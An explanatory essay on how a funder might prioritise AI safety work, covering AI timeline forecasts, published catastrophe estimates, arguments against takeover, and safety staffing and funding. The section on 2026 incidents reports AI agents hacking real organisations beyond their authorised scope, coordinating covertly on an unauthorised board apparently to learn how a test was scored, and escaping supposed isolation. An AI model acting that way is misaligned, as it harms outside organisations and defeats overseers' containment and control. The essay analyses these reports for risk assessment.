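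Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

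Ord's own forecast is wider still. He forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if it is misaligned, while also doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years. He warns policymakers that this uncertainty doesn't justify believing whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as though it won't, even though it probably won't. Governments also can't wait until the date is clear, because by then they may have time only for crude measures.

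### How leverage changes with the date

The expected value of planning for a scenario is its probability multiplied by how much extra effort would help if it happened. A forecast supplies only the probability. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor estimate the second factor for scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They deliberately leave aside how likely each scenario is.

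People who favour planning for an early arrival usually argue that few others are preparing for it and that it brings a higher risk of takeover, so there is more risk to remove. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points, but a later arrival also gives people time to train researchers, start organisations and understand the problem better. They mention growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community's resources, which would make those resources two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

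That growth is worth less to the funder than it seems. If her savings and the field's total spending both triple, her grant removes the same share of the risk as before under logarithmic returns. She gains by waiting only if her money grows faster than everyone else's, or if better ways of spending it appear.

MacAskill and Taylor think funders might well find better ways to spend money on safety later. In the 2035 or 2045 scenario, AI would probably improve more slowly after automating its own development than it would in the 2027 scenario. Funders might then have time to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research, without recruiting and training people. In the 2027 scenario, tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to spend usefully before the critical period ended, but an experienced researcher could start work immediately.

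The value of the future without a takeover also varies with the date. These are MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of the chance that it would be near-best:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| MacAskill | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Suppose someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, she would have to cut it by about 1.29 points on Taylor's estimates or 1.54 points on MacAskill's. In the 2045 scenario, she would have to cut it by about 1.75 points on Taylor's estimates or 1.58 points on MacAskill's. The 1.75 replaces a figure of 1.93, which is too high because it takes the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 to be 14%, when it is about 16%.

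The estimates for 2045 are low mainly because MacAskill and Taylor expect China and other authoritarian states to have more influence by then. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries in the 2027 scenario, 30% in the 2035 scenario and 50% in the 2045 scenario. She thinks such an advantage would lead to rule by fewer than 20 people about half the time. For the United States, her estimate of the chance of that outcome falls from 22% to 10% to 7% across the three scenarios, because a slower transition would make a coup harder.

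MacAskill and Taylor name extreme power concentration as the main reason an early arrival looks worse than 2035, but the chance of avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people hardly differs between the two dates. That difference alone would make the 2035 future only 5% better than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 8% better on MacAskill's. Most of the gap comes from their guesses about whether people with good enough values would have power, and whether those people would think well and bargain successfully. Less extreme concentration of power affects the first guess. Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the quality of people's thinking.

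They had expected a later arrival to lead to a better future because an early one seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds after working through the numbers. They think another attempt might change the order again, so the ranking of dates is weak evidence. The comparison is more useful for its break-even figures, which show how much more effective a researcher must be in the early scenario to justify choosing it.

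MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on the kind of work. They think experienced people who can start on takeover risk immediately probably meet that condition and should plan for an early arrival, whereas funders should plan for something closer to 2035. The 2027 scenario has become harder for a funder to influence since the note appeared in January 2026. By October 2026, she had fewer than 15 months left to choose a project, hire people and get results.

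People who want to improve the future if humans keep control should probably plan for advanced AI arriving around 2045. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely if advanced AI arrives later. MacAskill and Taylor are less sure how much these people could achieve. By 2045 researchers should understand the problems better, but the AI safety community may have lost its close links with the leading developers, especially if governments or Chinese companies have taken the lead. Present methods of building AI may also be unusually safe, since today's systems learn a great deal about human values from human writing. If later methods lack this advantage, a later arrival might not lower the risk of takeover.

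### Combining the two

To choose between plans, the funder has to multiply these estimates of leverage by the probability that the most important decisions about AI will come in each period. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, but people will make important decisions both before and after that milestone. Greenblatt has also endorsed a rough estimate of when those decisions will come, in which 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after 2036.

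A writer on AI policy has used these figures to show how much leverage can matter. Suppose that, compared with work in 2029–36, work before 2029 does three times as much good and work after 2036 does a third as much. The four shares become 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40 ÷ 3 = 0.133, which add up to 1.033. Dividing each by the total gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the least important of the four to the most important.

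These multipliers are very uncertain. The writer adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a grant-maker's internal survey in 2024, and says they may be totally wrong. Other multipliers give quite different results:

| Multiplier before 2029 | Multiplier after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
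| 1.5 | 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |

If the late multiplier is a third, the period before 2029 has the largest share of the weight when early work is more than 1.67 times as effective as work in 2029–36, but more than half only when it is at least 3.9 times as effective. A threefold multiplier therefore supports giving the next two years more attention than any other period, although 56% of the weight lies after 2028.

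Some decisions depend much less on the exact multiplier. The writer's example is a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, which would make a person 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. If advanced AI were sure to arrive at the end of 2033, she could work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. These options would be equally valuable, since five years at 1.4 times the effect is worth seven years at the normal rate.

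Greenblatt's distribution breaks the tie narrowly in favour of the degree. By studying, she would miss the 15% of importance that falls before 2029 but gain 40% of the 45% that falls in 2029–36, which is 18%. But if early work is three times as effective, the loss triples to 45% while the gain stays at 18%, so she should start work straight away.

Skipping the degree is better if early work is more than 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2 times as effective as work in 2029–36. The late multiplier makes no difference, because the degree has no effect after 2036. Someone who thinks early work is between 1.5 and 5 times as effective can therefore skip the degree without settling on an exact number.

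MacAskill and Taylor's estimates wouldn't change this either. If the threefold figure covers only the reduction in takeover risk, dividing it by their ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 gives about 2.3 and 1.9. This conclusion is less secure for someone who wants to improve the future after a successful transition. If MacAskill and Taylor are right that such work has more leverage later, the multiplier may be below one and the degree would be worth taking.

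### Plans that take years to pay off

Ord accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and he urges governments to do more to prepare for advanced AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. They may be undervaluing projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

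Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is still 80% of what it would be without that risk. A person's best option is often several times as good as the second best, so losing a fifth of its value may not change the choice. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should stick with it about half the time.

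The calculation for the book leaves out leverage. If the early scenarios carry 44% of the weight instead of 20%, the book loses 44% of its value, and options that produce results sooner are worth more. Ord himself says that present neglect sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. His argument is strongest for projects that could have very large benefits, because they can lose nearly half their value and still rank first.

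Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points but still thinks most people should concentrate on the scenario in which AI arrives early. He considers it reasonably likely, and he thinks work on it has more leverage because that scenario is riskier and more neglected, and because people can design their work for a world much like the present one. He also thinks that work for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work for a late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

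Suppose one project does 10 units of good if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late, while another does 2 units if AI arrives early and 10 if it arrives late. The first project is better if the early scenario has more than a third of the total weight. If each project instead did 10 units in its own scenario and the same smaller amount in the other, the early scenario would need more than half the weight for the first project to be better. If the early scenario has 44% of the weight, the first project is better only because it does more good in the late scenario than the second does in the early one.

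How useful work on an early arrival of advanced AI would be in a later scenario depends on the kind of work. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, different politicians will be in power, and developers may build AI differently. Influence over one of today's leading companies might then be of little use. People who had predicted disaster within a few years could also have lost their credibility, which would make work on an early arrival harmful in the later scenario. Experienced researchers and better methods for monitoring AI systems would probably keep more of their value.

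One of Ord's readers disputed his view that people in the field are already well prepared for an early arrival of advanced AI. The reader argued that the field puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI, even though a solution is less likely if little time remains. The reader also thought that most research on other problems rests on an unstated assumption that AI will arrive late, and had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if it came soon. If the reader is right, the field could be putting a lot of effort into the early scenario and still be badly prepared for it. Delaying AI, like building political will, would make the early scenario less likely rather than improve its outcome.

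## Whether misaligned AI is likely enough to come first

Many people who worry about existential catastrophe think AI alignment should get the next dollar before anything else. Their argument has four premises:

1. Misaligned AI has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. Extra work on alignment lowers that chance noticeably.
3. People are doing too little of this work.
4. No other pathway offers more good per unit of effort.

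The premises don't require AI takeover to be the likeliest catastrophe, because a dollar can lower total risk more when spent on a less likely danger, as with pathway B. How large a chance counts as substantial depends on the other premises. A 1% chance might be enough if extra spending reduced it a lot, and even 20% might be too little if no intervention worked. But if takeover is almost impossible, as some sceptics believe, the first premise is false and the argument fails.

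### Published estimates

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and published the results in 2023. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-range questions) and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making predictions and trying to persuade one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

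| Pathway | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |

The columns measure different risks. Ord's figure for AI covers only misaligned AI but includes outcomes that leave survivors, while the tournament's forecasts are for extinction caused by AI for any reason. Neither source gives a separate figure for power concentration or gradual disempowerment.

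Tournament participants also estimated the chance, by 2100, of a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts put it at 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the more likely cause, at 4%, compared with 2.1% for AI. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that we can learn little about the world from predictions this far apart.

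All these figures are now history. The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Three newer sources cover AI and give a median or a similar summary figure. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports the output of a project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

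| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
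| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | Any catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 15% |
| AI forecasters, autumn 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| AI forecasters, autumn 2026 | Catastrophe from any cause | 2050 | 8.5% |

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Just over a year later, the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The researchers also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the later survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of them think the risk is 1% or less. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they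 used to.

Estimates for the other pathways are patchier. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, or 1.5% if AI models passed certain tests of biological skill. Such an epidemic would be a far smaller disaster than extinction. For power concentration, the closest forecast from the 2026 panel is about dictatorship in general. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a chance of about 25% that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will be authoritarian by 2040. Most such regimes would presumably not be permanent.

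### What the figures leave out

In most of these surveys, catastrophes "caused by AI" include ones where the AI was not misaligned. For example, a dictator or terrorist using an obedient AI system to kill a billion people would count, even though alignment research would not have prevented it.

Researchers often worry more about what people will do with AI than about misalignment. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, which leaves at most 34% for misalignment. Still, more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 46% expressed substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, while 83% did so about the spread of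 false information.

A study by MIT researchers provides similar evidence. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, though a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. With cost-effective precautions, they thought five would still be above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation.

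If a third of the expert panel's 10% came from misaligned AI, the figure relevant to alignment would be about 3%. That fraction is an assumption, because the panel's published summary doesn't divide the risk this way. AI could also take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and counting those cases would raise the figure.

Asking people what worries them most is different from asking what they think is possible. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, and Portfolio reports that 3% of respondents in a survey of that size named existential risk as their main concern. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

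Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate at the start of the evening was around 50%. Among the 59 people who shared their answers from an invitation-only meeting on existential risk in February 2026, the median estimate was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. People attend such events partly because they already think the danger is high.

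Figures also change as people repeat them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at over 10%. The Irish Times article gives the deadline for the same forecast as 2030. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey's question also included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

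### The forecasters' record

Nobody can check forecasts of extinction, but the people who make them also forecast AI progress, and they have mostly expected it to be slower than it was. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, whereas in the 2022 tournament the median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when the 2024 survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098. The change in wording moved the date by 56 years, about three times as far as progress in AI had moved it since 2016.

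The superforecasters have since become less cautious about progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from 2026, the Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. In another 2026 report, the Institute acknowledged that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

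Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The 2026 panel helps separate the two because its members forecast the risk under both slow progress and rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median risk by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would therefore estimate the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. With the probabilities reversed, the estimate would be 8.4%. This calculation ignores intermediate rates of progress, but it shows how much correcting for past underestimates of speed could raise the estimated risk. Someone who already expects rapid progress would not need to make this correction.

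### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. They made this argument in 2024 and republished it as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). An insurer can use past fires to calculate the chance of a house fire, and an engineer can use tested physics to calculate the chance that a bridge fails. Nobody has a record of AI takeovers or a tested theory of them, so an estimate of 10% rests only on the forecaster's judgement. They also think governments owe citizens an explanation for costly policies, and that a guess is not an adequate one.

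In a 2023 talk, one AI researcher estimated how much of the world's future thinking AI systems would do, and what share of it would serve goals that are bad for humans. She said she had made up the inputs, such as the fraction of systems that would have goals of their own (28%) and the fraction of those goals that would be bad (half). In 27% of cases in her model, more thinking served bad futures than good ones. She then lowered the figure to about 18%, partly because AI systems with different bad goals would get in each other's way.

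Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a figure isn't a measurement. But their objection applies equally to very low estimates, so it doesn't show that takeover is improbable. They also don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel.

The difference between a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction could easily reverse a funder's ranking of pathways. Some of Hanania's readers thought the exact number hardly matters because a government should respond to both in much the same way, which may be true when a government is deciding whether to act.

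A forecast can also be low because the forecaster expects the work in question to be done. One reader pointed out that optimists may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. Similarly, a town may have few serious fires because its fire brigade is good, and that isn't a reason to close the fire station.

### Reasons to think takeover unlikely

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise around it. Narayanan tells Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that similar bottlenecks will delay the large effects of more capable AI, both good and bad. If so, society would have time to notice dangers and respond.

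AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits to how fast it can improve, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they may be right about the labour market in 2035, but not about how transformative AI will eventually be.

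Slow adoption is a stronger argument against some routes to takeover than others. A hospital may need ten years to change how it works, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of its newest model on the day it finishes training. A system that escaped from the developer's computers wouldn't have to wait for other institutions to adopt it. It would still have to gain power over an economy and armed forces that people run, and the bottlenecks that slow adoption would slow that too.

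Others emphasise physical obstacles. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares designing a virus to building with Lego without instructions. He says the order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more intelligent AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run.

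Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that AI would have to overcome major constraints in each case, but they could not rule extinction out. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Vermeer calls extinction forecasts prophecies because they all depend on assumptions nobody can test.

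These obstacles make extinction less likely, but they matter less for takeover. Killing the last survivors on remote islands is much harder than gaining control of the main governments and industries. A permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives. Vermeer's complaint about testing is fair for the scenario as a whole, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether AI systems deceive their overseers or break out of a restricted computer.

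The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit and that any system has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that later models will eventually surpass people. His answer shows that capabilities can keep growing, but not how much power they would bring. Pinker's point about experiments is one reason they might bring less than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

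### Two doubts from 2018, and runaway improvement

Some of the best-known doubts from inside effective altruism date from 2018. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that AI could be enormously important even if people at the time had little chance to influence it. He also thought the case for catastrophic accidents rested on a small number of imprecise arguments that few people had examined closely. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, argued that growth depends on many tools and skills across the whole economy, so one AI system was unlikely to get far ahead of everything else. He also pointed to slowing progress in computer hardware.

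Later evidence only partly answers these objections. Garfinkel's complaint about vague arguments is weaker now that researchers can observe AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Progress has also not slowed as Vinding's remarks on hardware might have suggested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that GPT-4 in 2023 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people about 3.5 minutes, and that Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had the same chance on tasks that take them at least 16 hours. But no system has outpaced the whole economy, so Vinding's main claim still stands.

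In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI able to do AI research will build better AI, which will do better research, until it is far beyond human control. He objects that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Physical limits and slow steps, such as running experiments, could also hold improvement back.

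The disagreement is about whether the available research effort grows faster than the effort required for further progress. Suppose each doubling of AI capability also doubles the available research effort, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole series would take 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 years if no physical limit stopped it first. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much effort, it takes 25% longer than the last and progress slows.

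Thorstad's evidence shows that the required effort grows, but not that it grows faster than AI could increase the effort available, because in the past only people could do the research. But if research has to wait for experiments or new chips, extra AI researchers would add less than the example assumes. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers thought self-improving AI already existed and 2.9% thought it never would, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

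If Thorstad is right, the most sudden kind of takeover is less likely. Steady progress could still produce systems that people can't control, though people would have more time to see this coming.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

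Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

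These cases are good evidence about how present systems behave. Models from two companies used means that nobody had authorised, and large numbers of agents cooperated to do it. Their goal was as trivial as a test score, so an AI system can do harm without hating anyone. But the companies had assigned them hacking tasks, and attacking the wrong target is different from deciding to attack without being told to. The number of break-ins is also weak evidence of how often agents could have left their test environment but didn't.

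The evidence about containment is more worrying. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it. The test was wrongly configured, which is a fairly ordinary mistake that better engineering can prevent, but companies will probably make similar mistakes with more capable systems too. The Los Angeles Times commentary blames the human handlers for encouraging the behaviour and then failing to pay attention. That is reasonable, but careless developers are part of how an AI takeover could happen.

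None of the incidents shows that AI could take lasting control of the world. To do that, it would have to aim at control, overcome governments and companies that were trying to stop it, and keep its position afterwards. One way to see how much the incidents should matter is to write the chance of takeover as a product:

chance of takeover = chance that developers build systems capable of it × chance that such systems try × chance that people fail to stop them × chance that their control lasts

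Suppose the funder's estimate at the start of the year was 60% × 20% × 40% × 75% = 3.6%. If she raises the second figure to 30% and the third to 50% because of the incidents, her estimate becomes 6.75%. A sceptic who agrees with her about everything except the first figure, which he puts at 5%, would go from 0.3% to about 0.56%. Both have nearly doubled their estimates, but they still disagree by a factor of 12, because the incidents are only weak evidence about whether anyone will build AI capable of defeating governments.

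The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports both sides. The company found a problem and held the model back, which is how sceptics expect developers to respond to warnings. Some members of the 2026 panel also expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. But shelving a release protects only the public, and the July agents did their damage from inside OpenAI. Developers' internal use of models could remain dangerous even if they never release them.

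Specialists still disagree about the evidence. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September that he now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November's TVW report, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger. If he is right, people should still worry about AI, but alignment may be the wrong thing to fund.

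### How low the probability could fall

The funder doesn't need to settle this dispute to know whether it affects her choice. If the same money always removes the same share of a pathway's risk, halving the probability of takeover halves the leverage of alignment work. Let the leverage ratio be the good that $10 million does when spent on alignment, divided by the good it does on the best other pathway. Then:

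lowest probability at which alignment stays first = present estimate ÷ leverage ratio

| Leverage ratio | If the present estimate is 10% | If the present estimate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.3% |

If the ratio were five and the estimated probability 10%, alignment would stay first until the probability fell below 2%. If the ratio were only 1.5, a fairly small reduction in the estimate could put another pathway ahead.

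Published probabilities give a starting point for the ratio if we assume for now that the same money removes the same share of every risk and that all the catastrophes are equally bad. Ord and the tournament experts both rate a catastrophe from misaligned AI three times as likely as one from engineered pandemics. The superforecasters rate it 38 times as likely. Their estimate of extinction from AI is much lower than Ord's or the experts', but their estimate for engineered pandemics is lower by an even larger factor. By their figures, the next most likely cause of extinction is nuclear war, at 0.074%, and extinction from AI is about five times as likely as that.

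The order is much less secure when the outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters put that risk at 2.1% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, so work on AI would have to remove about 1.9 times as large a share of the risk to come first. AI's lead in the experts' extinction forecasts could also disappear, because the tournament's figures for AI include misuse. If a third of the experts' 3% came from misaligned AI, misaligned AI would tie with engineered pandemics at 1%.

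People shouldn't lower one probability without considering the others. If AI develops slowly, the danger of AI-designed pathogens falls along with the danger of AI takeover, so the ratio between them may hardly change, but the ratio of takeover risk to nuclear war risk could change a lot. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributes about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

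## Whether more alignment work still changes much

Those ratios assume that the same money removes the same share of every risk. Whether that holds for misaligned AI depends on what further work could achieve and how much people already spend on the problem, which are the second and third premises of the case for putting alignment first. The third is easier to check because we can at least try to count people and dollars.

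### How many people work on AI safety

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. A researcher estimated these numbers mainly from the websites of about 115 organisations. About 110 people worked for leading AI developers and about 135 for governments, mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The rest were at charities, universities and smaller companies.

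The list leaves out most Chinese groups and many academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Of 954 safety papers accepted by two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, only 150 were backed by a known safety organisation or funder. But the list also includes some people at broad policy institutes who spend little of their time on advanced AI.

The figures for AI companies are the least certain. *Safety's rounding error* reports the count from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, as roughly 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The 2025 list had about 105 people at the same companies. Much of the gap is at OpenAI, with about 200 people in Olson's count and 25 in the earlier one, so the two counts probably define safety work differently. A broad definition would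 include people who stop chatbots from giving teenagers dangerous advice, though their work may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

### Who pays for it

Philanthropy is the best documented source of money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 funders, drawn mainly from public grant lists, job advertisements and announcements. Adding them up gives these totals:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
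|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten others | $97 million | $402 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because a few of these funders give to one another, and they leave out several smaller donors. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, since the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. The $409 million for Coefficient includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the organisation's 2025 total for technical AI safety, security and building up the field as $351 million. Coefficient committed slightly more than that in August 2026 alone. Some of the new grants will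 last two or three years, so spending will rise more slowly than commitments.

Nobody has published comparable totals for governments or companies. The AI Security Institute runs an alignment research fund of over £27 million, but part of it comes from companies and foundations. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Other developers may use a different share.

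Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts yearly investment in AI computing at hundreds of billions of dollars. Philanthropic spending on safety is less than 1% of even $200 billion. Much of the hardware serves customers rather than developing new models, so this comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research. It also doesn't measure how neglected safety work is, but it would matter if every new generation of AI needed new safety work, because the work required would then grow with development.

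### The next dollar and the next researcher

In 2025, $10 million would have increased philanthropic spending on AI safety by about 1.8%. In 2026, the same amount would increase it by about 0.5%. If returns are logarithmic, tractability hasn't changed and other funding has grown at the same rate, an extra dollar now does about 31% as much good as it did a year earlier.

The value of an additional skilled researcher may not have fallen along with the value of additional money. In a hypothetical field with 1,000 researchers, where every project needs one researcher and $1 million, a budget of $600 million funds 600 projects. Another $1 million would add a project, but another researcher would have no funding. If the budget grows to $1.8 billion, the field can run 1,000 projects with $800 million left over, so it can only add a project by adding a researcher.

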